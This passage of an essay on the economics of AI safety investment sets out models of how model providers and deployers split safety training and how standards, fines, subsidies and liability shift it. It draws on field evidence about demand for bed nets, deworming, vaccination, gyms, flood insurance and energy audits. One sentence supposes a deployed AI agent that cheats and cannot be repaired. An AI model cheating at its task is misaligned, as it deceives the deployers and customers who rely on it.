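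The effect can be large. Suppose there are eight deployers and γ, the similarity of their products, is 0.6 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Each deployer wants the equivalent of 100 examples, but industry profit would be highest at 50. The second 50 cost each deployer $100 and add only $50 per deployer to industry earnings.

But customers gain from the lower prices. Tsoy's measure of market welfare, which adds customers' gains to profits, is highest at about 95, so the eight deployers' level of 100 is only slightly too high. This measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers, which the paper covers only in an appendix. If that harm is as large per unit as the deployer's own accident cost, and training prevents it equally well, the best level rises to about 129, and the eight deployers are spending too little. Harm that training can't prevent lowers the best level,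 because it is a reason to sell less of the product. The overinvestment result is therefore poor evidence that competition protects the public.

More competition can also mean less safety. With sixteen deployers sharing the same market instead of eight, each sells less and has less to gain from a lower unit cost, so k_m falls from 100 to about 77. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, find a similar danger when two deployers rent a model from one provider and pay to improve its quality. Policies that increase price competition reduce the deployers' margins and can leave them with less reason to invest in quality, whereas increasing competition over quality always benefits consumers in their analysis. Safety could work like quality in this respect, but only if customers can see how safe each product is.

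### Why eight deployers do not pay for training they all want

Unlike any deployer, the provider can train the model once for everyone. It may still do too little safety training, because bargaining gives it only part of what the deployers save.

In the example with eight deployers, suppose ρ is 0.5, each example costs the provider 12.5 cents, and the fee is a flat subscription. If the provider and each deployer have equal bargaining power, they split the gain from each deal equally. The provider then maximizes its profit by collecting 1,024 examples, which are worth 32 to each deployer. The industry's profit would be highest if the provider collected 4,096, which are worth 64 to each deployer.

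The additional 3,072 examples would cost the provider $384. Each of the eight deployers would then collect 32 fewer examples of its own and save $64, for a total of $512. But the provider's fees would rise by only half of that, $256, so it would lose $128 on the extra training.

The deployers could make up the difference by each contributing $20 in advance, which would leave the provider $32 ahead. Each deployer would save $64, pay $32 more in fees and $20 in contributions, and come out $12 ahead. No single deployer would pay the missing $128 alone, since its own gain after the higher fee is only $32. If the other seven contribute $20 each, they cover the $128, so the eighth does better by keeping its money. This is a collective-action problem, because each deployer would rather let the others pay even though all would gain from paying together. Tsoy's deployers have no way to solve it, because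 each bargains separately after the provider has done its training.

Real customers have some influence over their provider. More than 100 of them worked with Anthropic on its new monitoring system, though they mainly wanted it to protect privacy.

In this example the provider's shortfall wastes money but does not reduce safety, because each deployer adds 68 examples instead of 36, which keeps the total at 100. The shortfall does reduce safety when the provider's training is so cheap that the deployers add none of their own. At 2.3 cents per example, the provider would supply the equivalent of 120 examples. That is too few to maximize market welfare, which would be highest at about 146, but more than the 100 that would maximize the industry's profit.

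How a provider charges also affects how much it contributes. A per-token fee raises the cost of each additional sale, so the deployer sells less, and every dollar the provider collects costs the deployer about $1.29. The provider can therefore recover less of the value of its training, and its contribution falls from 32 to about 25. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based sales, so in this respect the real market resembles the per-token version of the model.

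In an appendix, Tsoy argues that competition between providers would lower fees but leave safety investment unchanged, provided that switching is difficult. If switching is easy, providers undercut each other until they make no profit from serving customers. Developers who can change models within minutes are closer to the second case, so the result for a single provider is a less reliable guide to 2026.

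### Standards, audits, fines and subsidies

The table applies Tsoy's formulas to the eight deployers. All amounts are in equivalents of a deployer's own examples.

| Policy | Provider supplies | Each deployer adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 68 | 100 |
| Deployers must reach 80 | 32 | 68 | 100 |
| Deployers must reach 150 | 32 | 118 | 150 |
| Provider must supply 64 | 64 | 36 | 100 |
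| Provider must supply 150 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Fines double b | 32 | 109 | 141 |
| Subsidy halves deployers' training costs | 16 | 125 | 141 |
| Subsidy halves the provider's training costs | 64 | 36 | 100 |

A minimum standard for deployers does nothing if it is below what they already do. A moderate standard for the provider doesn't make the chatbots safer either, but it gets the provider to do the shared training that the deployers could not arrange themselves. A regulator would enforce this standard by auditing the provider's model. The standard lowers the provider's profits, while a subsidy produces the same training without that loss. The government could recover some of the subsidy by taxing the companies that benefit.

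The policies that raise the total also have drawbacks. Strict standards and fines lower profits, so some deployers may decide not to use AI, and a provider may leave the market. Supplying 150 would cost this provider about $2,800, compared with $128 without a rule. Subsidies avoid this problem but need public money.

Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, meaning that a regulator can measure how likely accidents are and fine companies enough to make them comply. This is a strong assumption. Pre-release tests often predict real-world behaviour poorly, so a deployer required to reach 150 might reach it only on the regulator's test.

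The law could also make the provider liable for accidents. Tsoy finds that safety doesn't change if the law merely moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the provider, because the provider passes the cost on through its fees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the economics of accident law, which is that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a party that bears none of the loss will tend to underinvest in preventing it. The two differ on how well contracts work. In this part of Tsoy's model, the provider and each deployer bargain over both the fee and the deployer's safety training, so they can agree on precautions whichever of them is liable. If they can't write or enforce such a contract, who bears the loss matters much more.

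### When a weak standard backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a standard that is too low can make AI less safe, whereas in Tsoy's model it has no effect. In their model, a provider creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for one use. The two agree on how to divide the revenue before either invests.

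In a simple case, revenue equals the final level of safety, the provider and the specialist split that revenue evenly, and each has costs equal to the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, the provider brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Each company then receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the specialist, but not the provider, to reach 0.49. The provider can stop investing, because the specialist must make up the difference. The provider then earns 0.245 without spending anything. The specialist keeps about 0.005, just enough to stay in business, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. Without the rule, the provider would keep investing, because if it stopped, the specialist would still add only 0.25 and the provider's earnings would fall to 0.125.

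The drop can be larger than 0.01. With an even split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the level of that standard, so the lowest of these standards removes almost a quarter of the safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split that leaves both companies a share of the revenue, some weak standard reduces safety.

*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the research in July 2026, and Gizmodo covered it under the headline *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026). The headline is too broad, because in the simple case a standard below 0.375 changes nothing, and one that also covers the provider can help everyone. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. The companies could not rely on a promise to reach these levels, because once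 the provider had invested, the specialist would gain by adding less than it had agreed to. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer's model, which simplifies costs and does not directly model competition or bargaining. The costs matter because they determine how a deployer responds to a less safe model. In Tsoy's model, the deployer makes up the whole difference, so a standard below the existing total level of safety gives the provider no new reason to cut back. In Laufer's, an unregulated deployer adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, so a standard can force it to do work that the provider would otherwise have done.

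Both responses are plausible. A travel agency can keep adding examples until its chatbot describes the refund rules correctly, but it may have no way to repair an agent that cheats. Neither paper has data on which response is more common. A regulator without that data can still avoid the backfire in Laufer's model by setting the deployers' standard at or above the level of safety the market already provides. If the standard is too high, though, the deployers may stop using AI.

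## Demand for bed nets, deworming pills and vaccinations

The deployers in Tsoy's and Laufer's models know what prevention is worth to them and buy accordingly. To find out whether real buyers do the same, researchers need to offer people a preventive product whose effects are already understood, at randomly assigned prices. Nobody seems to have done this with an AI safety feature. Economists have done it with health products, mostly in poor countries, where public-health agencies have long argued over whether to charge for prevention or give it away.

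### From free to sixty cents

A bed net treated with insecticide keeps malarial mosquitoes off the person sleeping under it and kills some that would have bitten the neighbours. *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?* (Cohen and Dupas, 2010) describes an experiment with 20 prenatal clinics in western Kenya. Five clinics gave nets to pregnant women, eleven sold them for 10, 20 or 40 Kenyan shillings, and four were a comparison group. Even the highest price, about $0.60, covered a tenth of the cost.

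In *The Illusion of Sustainability*, Kremer and Miguel (2007) studied a charity's deworming programme in 75 Kenyan primary schools, where over 90% of pupils had intestinal worms. After two or three years of free pills, the charity started charging families at 25 randomly chosen schools. The fee averaged just over $0.30 per child, about a fifth of the cost of treatment.

For *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (2007), Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro sent sellers door to door in poor districts of Lusaka, Zambia. The sellers offered 1,004 households each a bottle of chlorine solution, enough to disinfect a family's drinking water for about a month. The price varied at random between 300 and 800 kwacha, or about 9 to 25 cents.

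| Product | Price | Share who took it |
|---|---|---|
| Bed net, Kenya | Free | 99% |
| | $0.15 | about 92% |
| | $0.30 | about 82% |
| | $0.60 | about 39% |
| Deworming pills, Kenya | Free | 75% |
| | About $0.30 per child | 19% |
| Water disinfectant, Zambia | About $0.09 | nearly 80% |
| | About $0.25 | about 50% |

Small fees deterred many people in all three places, but the sharpest drop in demand did not always come between free and the lowest price. Most of the Kenyan women who would take a free net would also pay 30 cents for one, but demand collapsed between 30 and 60 cents. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because only three clinics charged each of the two higher prices. For deworming, almost any fee seems to have been too high. The charity charged per family, so parents with several children at the school paid less per child, but they were no more likely to pay. The Zambian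 sellers never offered the bottle for free, so their results can't show whether zero is a special price.

### Whether a price finds the people who need the product

The experiments tested two arguments for charging. Supporters of charging say that a price keeps the product from people who would waste it, and some add that people value what they have paid for. The experiments found little support for the second argument. In Kenya and Zambia, some buyers who had agreed to a price got a surprise discount, so people who were equally willing to pay paid different amounts. Those who paid more were no more likely to use the net or the disinfectant.

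The first idea had more support in Zambia, where the price screened out some people who wanted the product for purposes other than treating drinking water. About two weeks after the sale, Ashraf and colleagues asked buyers whether they had treated their drinking water and tested it for chlorine. For each extra 100 kwacha (3 cents) that buyers had agreed to pay, the share using the product in drinking water was three to four percentage points higher. Other households apparently used it to wash clothes and clean toilets.

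But the price did not select the households with the most to gain. Diarrhoea is most dangerous to small children, yet families with small children or a pregnant woman were no more willing to pay than others. The Kenyan results are similar. When deworming treatment carried a fee, pupils with worms were no more likely to get it than pupils without them. Cohen and Dupas measured anaemia, a common sign of malaria in pregnancy, and found that women who bought nets were no more anaemic than clients of the comparison clinics. The 40-shilling price may have selected for wealth instead, since women who paid it were more likely to be able to read and to own shoes and livestock, though the sample was small.

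Charging did little to raise use among net owners, so it mostly reduced the number of women protected. When researchers visited homes some weeks later, 65% of clients offered free nets were using one, compared with 15% of those asked to pay 40 shillings. Cohen and Dupas estimated how many children's lives each policy would save under nine sets of assumptions about how nets work. Free nets would save the most lives in all nine. In the middle case, they would save 27 lives per 1,000 clients at $284 per life, while nets at 40 shillings would save 8 at $339 per life. Under some of the other assumptions, charging cost less per life saved.

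J-PAL, a research centre that runs many such trials, reports in its summary *Free Distribution or Cost Sharing?* that this experiment and others like it helped persuade policymakers to reduce fees for important preventive products.

### A kilogram of lentils

Vaccination in rural India was free, but most children still did not get it. *Improving immunisation coverage in rural India* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2010) studied villages around Udaipur, where fewer than 2% of small children had all the recommended vaccines at the start. One reason was that 45% of nurses were absent from their health centres on a typical working day, and a full course takes at least five visits.

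The researchers randomly divided 134 villages into three groups. In 30 villages, a charity held a vaccination camp on a fixed day every month, and a social worker told mothers about it. Another 30 had the same camps, but parents also received a kilogram of lentils at each vaccination and a set of metal plates when the child finished the course. The lentils were worth about a dollar, or three quarters of a day's wage. The other 74 had only the usual government service. About 18 months later, 6% of children aged one to three were fully vaccinated in the villages without camps, 18% in those with camps and 39% in those with camps and rewards.

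The rewards also cut the cost per fully vaccinated child from about $56 to $28. Staff had to be at the camp for three hours whether four children came or thirteen, so a busier camp spread their wages over more vaccinations.

Banerjee and colleagues attribute the effect of the lentils to procrastination. More than three quarters of the children in villages with plain camps got at least one injection, so their parents can't have had strong objections to vaccines. The parents came two or three times and then stopped, which looks like present bias. Suppose a visit takes 40 rupees' worth of a mother's time today and is worth 50 rupees to her after ordinary discounting. A mother without present bias goes, but one whose β is 0.7 values the benefit at 35 rupees and puts off the visit, perhaps intending to go next month. Lentils worth 40 rupees make up for her time immediately.

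The experiment can't rule out a duller explanation, though. A perfectly patient mother who thinks the visit is worth only 35 rupees would also stay at home without lentils and go with them. The pattern of dropping out counts somewhat against this, but it is also a puzzle for present bias, which doesn't explain why parents who put off the fourth visit had not put off the first. Later injections may seem less valuable than early ones, or a child's fever after the first may make the next visit more costly. (Direct measurements of present bias come in the next section.)

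A much larger experiment in another Indian state, Haryana, compared 75 combinations of rewards, text-message reminders and local volunteers who spread the word. *Selecting the Most Effective Nudge* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the combination that raised vaccinations most used all three and increased them by 44%. The combination that produced the most vaccinations per dollar used only reminders and volunteers whom villagers considered good at passing on news. It produced about 9% more vaccinations per dollar than the ordinary service. Rewards are expensive when they go to parents who would have come anyway, and Udaipur had very few such parents. The success of reminders suggests that some parents had forgotten, which costs less to fix than impatience.

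### Lack of cash

A family that doesn't have 40 shillings can't buy a 40-shilling net, however much it wants one. Cohen and Dupas think a lack of cash probably held back the Kenyan women, who already knew about bed nets from years of advertising and mostly used the nets they got. In support of this, women on their first visit to the clinic were more sensitive to the price than returning women, perhaps because the returning women had learned the price and brought the money. If cash was the problem, the women were underpaying relative to what the net was worth to them, but not by mistake.

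Loans can help families buy bed nets. *Micro-Loans, Insecticide Treated Bednets, and Malaria* (Tarozzi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial that offered nets on small loans in Orissa (now Odisha), India. Despite a relatively high price, 52% of households bought at least one. The paper attributes much of the low demand in earlier studies to a shortage of cash. But a loan also delays payment, which would appeal to a present-biased family even if it had the cash. The main comparison groups received free nets or no offer, so the 52% does not show how many families would have paid cash.

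Lack of cash is a poor explanation for the low demand for disinfectant and deworming pills. A week's cooking oil for a family in Lusaka cost about six times as much as the most expensive bottle of disinfectant. In the Kenyan schools, the fee reduced deworming treatment about as much among families with an iron roof, a sign of relative wealth, as among families without one.

### What people learn from using the product

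Parents might also refuse to pay because they don't know what the product does. This seems unlikely for the disinfectant, since over 99% of the Lusaka households named the brand when asked which water treatments they had heard of. It is more plausible for deworming pills, since Kenyan parents could name, on average, fewer than two of ten common symptoms of worms. The charity therefore trained teachers, gave lectures and put up wall charts, which cost about as much per pupil as deworming drugs did in a programme in neighbouring Tanzania. A year later, the pupils were no cleaner, no more likely to wear shoes and no less likely to bathe in infected water.

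Experience can teach people more than a lecture, but it doesn't always raise demand. Pascaline Dupas's *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products* (2014) describes an experiment in which Kenyan households received vouchers for a new and better type of bed net at random prices from zero to 250 shillings. A year later, Dupas offered all of them a second net at 150 shillings, more than the most heavily subsidized households had been asked to pay for the first. A large subsidy on the first net made households more willing to pay for the second, although many aid workers had feared that people who received a cheap net would refuse to pay more for the next one. Dupas attributes this to learning and finds no sign that the earlier low price had fixed people's idea of what a net should cost.

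The more people learned about deworming pills, the less they wanted them. Kremer and Miguel asked parents whom they talked to, and relied on the charity's random choice of which schools to treat first. For each additional contact who had a child in an early school, parents were about three percentage points less likely to have their own children treated. Parents with more such contacts were also more likely to call the drugs "not effective".

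The two results are consistent if experience moves people's willingness to pay towards what the product is worth to them personally. Someone who sleeps under a good net notices fewer bites that night and may have fewer fevers that season. A child who takes a deworming pill may have a stomach ache the same day, while any improvement comes gradually over months. The child also soon picks up worms again. Other people get most of the benefit, three quarters of it by Kremer and Miguel's estimate, because a treated child spreads fewer worms. A family that fully understood this would count only the remaining quarter, so better information could easily lower its willingness to pay.

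Researchers disagree about how large the total benefit of deworming is. A 2019 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that treating all children in an area did not appear to improve average growth, school performance or survival. If that is right, the parents who refused to pay may have judged well. But *Twenty-Year Economic Impacts of Deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) found that pupils from the Kenyan schools who had received two or three more years of treatment earned 13% more per hour as adults. Parents deciding whether to pay 30 shillings in 2001 could not have learned about these later earnings from their neighbours.

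### Insured patients who give up valuable drugs

Richer patients respond less to prices. Kremer and Miguel cite a large American experiment in which a 10% increase in the price of medical care reduced its use by only about 2%. This reduction would not be a concern if patients gave up only care that did little for them, and economists have traditionally assumed something like this. On this view, a patient who stops taking a drug when the charge rises from $10 to $30 a month must have valued it at less than $30.

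Katherine Baicker, Sendhil Mullainathan and Joshua Schwartzstein reject that inference in *Behavioral Hazard in Health Insurance* (2015). They use "behavioral hazard" for the misuse of care through mistakes, such as forgetting, impatience or false beliefs. In their model, a patient accepts a treatment if

b + ε > p

where b is the true benefit to the patient, ε is the patient's error and p is the price the patient pays. Suppose a heart drug costs $100 a month to supply and is worth $300 to a patient who acts as if it were worth $20. Then ε is −$280. The patient takes the drug at a charge of $10 and gives it up at $30. An economist who looked only at demand would conclude that the higher charge had saved at least $70 by ending a wasteful purchase, when it had really destroyed $200 of value. The error can also be positive, as when patients demand antibiotics for a cold, and in that case a higher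 charge does good.

Amitabh Chandra, Evan Flack and Ziad Obermeyer tested how patients choose in *The Health Costs of Cost-Sharing* (2024). They used a quirk of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. Its drug plans covered most costs up to a yearly limit, after which patients had to pay much more. People who joined in the month they turned 65 got the same limit regardless of the month, so someone born in February had to make it last eleven months and someone born in September only four. Birth month otherwise has little to do with health, so this is close to an experiment.

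People with smaller monthly budgets took fewer drugs, and each $100 reduction raised the death rate by about 14%. Patients at high risk of a heart attack cut back on statins, the drugs most likely to protect them, more than low-risk patients did. Some of the deaths may have come from stopping certain drugs abruptly, so the result probably overstates what patients would lose by never starting them.

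Almost all the benefit of a statin goes to the person who takes it, so patients who give one up to save a few dollars are underpaying by the standard of their own long-run interest, even if effects on other people are ignored. Their doctors had prescribed the drug, so they had expert advice that it was worth taking. Lack of cash may have played a part for some, but an earlier version of the study found similar patterns among patients in different social and economic circumstances.

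### Lessons for selling AI safety features

Unlike the Kenyan women, large companies can easily afford the product, so a loan to buy AI monitoring software would make little difference to them. It could matter to a small start-up. A manager in a rich company may also act like someone short of cash near the end of the budget year, in which case the seller could delay the bill.

The difference between nets and deworming pills suggests that free trials suit some AI safety features better than others. A trial should work for a feature whose benefit shows quickly, such as a grounding check. It could backfire for a classifier that stops strangers from making weapons, because the deployer would notice only the interruptions, just as a parent notices a child's stomach ache after a deworming pill but not the drop in infections across the district. For such features, the deworming results support building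 the safeguard into the model for everyone, paid for by a regulator or from the provider's other revenue.

An optional fee would probably also attract the wrong deployers. If AI buyers resemble the Zambian households, those who pay for a monitoring tool will be the ones who intend to read its alerts, which is useful, but not necessarily the ones whose agents can do the most damage.

Sellers could also offer small, immediate rewards, like the lentils given to parents who brought their children to be vaccinated. A provider that wants deployers to keep monitoring switched on could take a little off each month's bill while it stays on, so that the reward comes at the same time as the inconvenience. The Haryana results suggest trying reminders first, at least for deployers that meant to set up a safeguard but haven't done so.

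It is much harder to tell whether an AI buyer who refuses a safety feature is making a mistake, because no such feature has evidence as strong as that for statins or bed nets. Chandra and colleagues could call the patients' choices harmful because clinical trials had shown what statins do, and trials in Africa had found that treated nets cut child deaths by at least a fifth where malaria was the leading killer. A company that turns down a safeguard might be making the same mistake as a heart patient who stops taking statins, or it might have noticed that nobody has shown the safeguard works.

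## How people and companies treat costs that come late or seldom

The parents in Udaipur who stopped after two or three injections may have been procrastinating, or they may have thought the later injections were less useful. An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by having people make the same choice twice, once in advance and once on the day the unpleasant part is due. If only the timing has changed, people who change their minds are probably present-biased.

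### Tedious work, today or next week

*Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) reports a seven-week experiment at the University of California, Berkeley. Participants copied lines of blurry Greek letters and completed rows of Tetris, at a little under a minute per task. In week 1 they decided how much to do in week 2 and how much in week 3. They could put up to 50 tasks of each kind in week 2, and each one reduced the work left for week 3 by between half a task and one and a half tasks. In week 2 they made the same decisions again, with the earlier batch now due that day. The researchers then picked one decision at random for each participant to carry out. Everyone who finished got $100 in week 7, so the decisions affected the timing of the work but not the pay.

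Participants initially assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2. When the day came, they cut this by about 9%, to 24.1. In the β–δ formula, this corresponds to a β of 0.89, so tedium a week away counts for about 11% less than the same tedium today. The same people also divided $20 between cash on the spot and cash three or six weeks later, at various interest rates. They were much more consistent about money, for which Augenblick and colleagues estimate a β of 0.97, or 0.99 using only the three-week delays. A person's impatience about work did not help predict their impatience about money.

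In week 4, participants could choose whether their advance plan or their decision on the day would have a 90% chance of counting. When the choice was free, 59% favoured the plan, mainly those who in week 2 had reduced their work when the day came. This supports present bias over other explanations, such as a busy week. But hardly anyone would pay more than 25 cents to be bound by the plan. The bidding procedure may have been too crude to measure small amounts, but the bids provide no evidence that people will pay much to protect themselves against their own procrastination.

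Other researchers have found the same difference between effort and money but disagree about its size. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles that used the same method. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* covers 86 studies and finds stronger bias, especially for rewards other than money. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, paid people online to type strings of characters over three days.

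| Source | β for effort | β for money |
|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Imai and colleagues | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* | 0.75 (all non-monetary rewards) | 0.94 |
| Cerrone and colleagues | 0.70 to 0.79 | 0.95 to 1.09 |

Selective reporting may account for some of the present bias in these figures. Imai and colleagues found signs that people who study present bias are slightly more likely to report results that show it. Most of their corrections leave β for effort between 0.90 and 0.93, but one raises it to 0.99, which would mean almost no present bias. However, the usual design may hide some present bias, because participants who put off work today know that a random draw may pick a different decision to carry out. Reddinger (2025) made the immediate consequence certain and found far greater present bias.

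Cerrone and colleagues also asked participants to predict their own later choices. Participants expected to take on 10% fewer tasks when the work was due the same day, but they took on 14% fewer. About three quarters foresaw the direction of their bias, if not its full size. So most people are partly naive, and only a minority resemble the naive buyer who sincerely plans every year to act next year.

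### Whether choices about money measure patience

In the first section's example, a β of 0.7 reduced what a company would pay for a safety feature from $76,000 to $53,200. A β of 0.7 is at the low end for tedious work and much too low for money. With the β of 0.97 that Augenblick and colleagues found for money, the company would pay about $73,700.

But a β near 1 for money may reveal little about patience, as *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) argues. Someone offered $100 today or $110 in a month should take the $110 if she can borrow at less than 10% a month, however impatient she is, because she can borrow whatever she wants to spend today. Her choice then shows what it costs her to borrow. People also seldom spend money on the day it arrives. In the standard economic model, a $100 windfall at age 20 raises a person's daily spending by about a penny.

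Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*, tested the objection on students in San Diego who all had accounts at the same bank. Some students chose when to receive up to $21 by instant transfer, and others chose when to pay it. Both groups could save and borrow on the same terms, so they would have made equivalent choices if the objection were right, but they didn't. When the experiment offered no interest, students did best by receiving everything early or paying everything late, because their savings accounts earned interest. Three quarters of the receivers chose the best plan, but only 14% of the payers did.

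Students who had to pay money may be a better guide to buyers than students who received it. Those who chose when to receive money in the usual way showed no clear present bias. The estimate of present bias was largest for students who got $22 at the start and then chose when to pay it back. They were more inclined to postpone a payment due that day than one due in four weeks, although the estimate is imprecise because there were so few of them. Earlier experiments found that people choose consistently over time, but that finding may apply better to receiving money than to paying it.

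The objection is a poor explanation of how students behave when $21 is at stake, but it is more convincing for a company with a credit line and a finance department. We should therefore expect a company to be fairly patient about spending money on a safeguard, while its engineers keep putting off the afternoon's work of switching it on.

### Gym members who seldom go

People also misjudge how they will use what they buy. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs for about three years. Members could pay a flat monthly fee, pay for a year at once, or buy a pass at $10 a visit. Those who chose a flat fee of more than $70 a month went about 4.3 times a month, so each visit cost them over $17. Four out of five would have saved money by paying per visit. The average loss was about $600 of the roughly $1,400 paid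 over the whole membership.

The members seem to have expected to exercise more than they did. In a separate survey, 48 people who belonged to health clubs predicted an average of 9.5 visits in the following month, while the members in the study went 4.17 times. Monthly members typically waited 2.3 full months after their last visit to cancel. They paid extra for the right to cancel at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to stay enrolled beyond a year, because monthly contracts renewed automatically and annual ones lapsed.

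Some members may have chosen the flat fee to make each visit free and so push themselves to go. That would explain why they paid $17 a visit, but not why they overestimated their attendance or took so long to cancel. Pressure from salespeople could explain most of the findings about contracts, but not the survey results. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence about future self-control or efficiency is the simplest explanation.

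Exercise prevents illness, so these people were paying too much for prevention and getting too little of it. An AI buyer could make the same mistake with a monitoring tool. Suppose a deployer pays $2,000 a month for a tool that raises 100 alerts a month, expecting its staff to read them all at a price of $20 each. If the staff read only 40, the deployer pays $50 per alert read, and the 60 unread alerts protect nobody. The vendor's revenue would still look like strong demand for safety, and automatic renewal would sustain it for a while after the staff stopped reading alerts altogether.

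### Floods and food poisoning

Rare harms can come soon. A household that buys flood insurance might need it within weeks. Present bias is therefore only part of the reason people neglect rare harms, and a constant β cannot explain why their interest in these harms rises and falls.

*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) compared records of large regional floods in the United States with records of flood insurance policies. The number of policies jumped in the year after a flood, then fell steadily back to its earlier level. In communities that did not flood but shared a television market with one that did, the number of policies rose by a third as much. News coverage probably persuaded some of these residents to buy, since their own homes had not been flooded.

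One more flood should not change an informed person's estimate very much. Suppose a town has had one flood in 100 years. A resident who knows this puts the yearly chance at about 1%, and at about 2% after a second flood. A resident who remembers only the last ten years puts it at zero before the second flood, 10% afterwards, and zero again ten years later. Gallagher finds that the purchases fit a model in which people learn sensibly from experience but forget or never knew about older floods. In a summary of the research, Gallagher (2014) notes that homeowners made little use of information about floods from many years ago, even though detailed risk maps that accounted for those floods were available.

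Insurance Business' *Plugging the flood insurance protection gap with behavioral economics* reports that purchases can stay clearly above normal for nine years after a flood. Even so, Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two thirds of flood-exposed properties in the US have no flood insurance. Not all of these owners are making a mistake, since some premiums may cost more than the protection is worth. The rise and fall in purchases is better evidence of error than the low level of coverage, because a household's true risk seldom rises for a few years after a flood and then drops back.

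Researchers have also looked at how the choice is presented. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* describes protection as a choice between a certain small cost and a small chance of a much larger one. The gamble can look acceptable when people consider one year at a time. A 1% yearly chance of a flood amounts to a 26% chance over a 30-year mortgage. Insurance Business reports that research at Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, suggested homeowners would find the 26% figure easier to grasp. A fair presentation would also add up 30 years of premiums.

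People also respond too little to the size of a harm. In *Diminishing Willingness to Pay per Quality-Adjusted Life Year* (2011), Kevin Haninger and James Hammitt asked 2,858 US adults whether they would buy a more expensive food that was less likely to make them ill. The illness varied in severity and duration. For small risks, economic theory predicts that preventing an illness twice as bad should be worth nearly twice as much. The amounts people would pay rose much more slowly.

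The choices were hypothetical, and people may answer more carefully when they are spending their own money. But if buyers of AI responded the same way, the shortfall would be greatest for the worst harms. Suppose a deployer would pay $1,000 to remove a 1% chance of a $100,000 incident, which is what that protection is worth. If the incident were ten times as costly and the deployer would pay only twice as much, it would pay $2,000 for protection worth $10,000. A provider competing for this customer would do better to prevent many small mishaps than one large disaster.

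### Energy audits

*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* begins by observing that companies, like individuals, often fail to protect themselves against rare catastrophes. Direct evidence of how companies weigh early costs against later benefits is easier to find for electricity bills than for catastrophes.

In *Information Programs for Technology Adoption* (2004), Soren Anderson and Richard Newell studied what US manufacturing plants did after government-sponsored energy audits. The auditors recommended specific projects and estimated the cost and yearly savings of each. The plants carried out only about half. Their decisions implied that an investment had to pay for itself in roughly one to two years, a return of 50% to 100% a year. Small and medium-sized firms say they use similar payback rules, so the rejections were probably deliberate.

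By this measure, companies can be less patient than their customers. Cohen and colleagues describe an early study in which households choosing an air conditioner acted as if they wanted a return of about 20% a year on a more efficient model. In a later study, car buyers discounted future fuel savings at a rate close to the interest on a car loan. These figures also reflect what people know and notice, not only how patient they are. Still, they suggest that whether a benefit is familiar, as spending less on petrol is, can matter more than whether the buyer is a business.

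The plants also responded about 40% more strongly to a project's upfront cost than to its yearly savings, so a 10% lower cost increased the chance of adoption as much as 14% higher savings. Impatience alone would not explain this difference, although it looks like present bias. Even a plant that counts every future dollar as 50 cents should find a project equally improved when its cost halves and when its savings double. The difference makes more sense if the plant has little cash for new projects, or if it trusts the cost, which is a price quote, more than the savings, which are a forecast. A plant might reasonably suspect that the largest promised savings are exaggerated.

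A rejected project may also have been a poor investment. Suppose a new motor costs $10,000 and the auditors expect it to save $8,000 a year, so that it pays for itself in 15 months. If installing it stops production for a day at a cost of $6,000, and it really saves only $4,000 a year, it takes four years to pay for itself. The plant manager may know this when the auditor doesn't. Adding a safeguard to an AI system can have similar hidden costs.

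Still, the auditors gave each plant expert information about its own situation, which is much of what people propose for AI safety, and plants did not adopt about half of their recommendations. Anderson and Newell conclude that subsidies for efficient equipment may work better than higher energy prices, because plants focus more on the initial cost. Similarly, helping AI deployers set up a safeguard may persuade more of them to use it than a larger estimate of the losses it prevents.

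### Profit forecasts and injured workers

Managers can also be impatient because others judge them on this quarter's results. Stock market analysts forecast a company's profits, and the share price often falls if the company misses the forecast. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel compared these forecasts with the injury and illness records of individual workplaces. Injury and illness rates were higher in companies that met or only just beat a forecast than in companies that missed it or beat it comfortably.

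Companies that just met their forecasts had more injuries than companies that comfortably beat them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if busy companies simply had both more profit and more accidents. In the companies that just met their forecasts, employees had heavier workloads, and managers spent unusually little on things they could easily postpone. Some managers had apparently reached the target by pushing staff harder and cutting items such as maintenance or training. The study cannot prove this, because companies that land just above a forecast may differ from others in ways that were not measured.

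If this explanation is right, the people involved need not have been present-biased. A manager who expects a bonus this year and a new job the next may be rational to cut safety, because the manager gets the benefit and someone else suffers the injury. Making that manager more patient or better informed would not help much.

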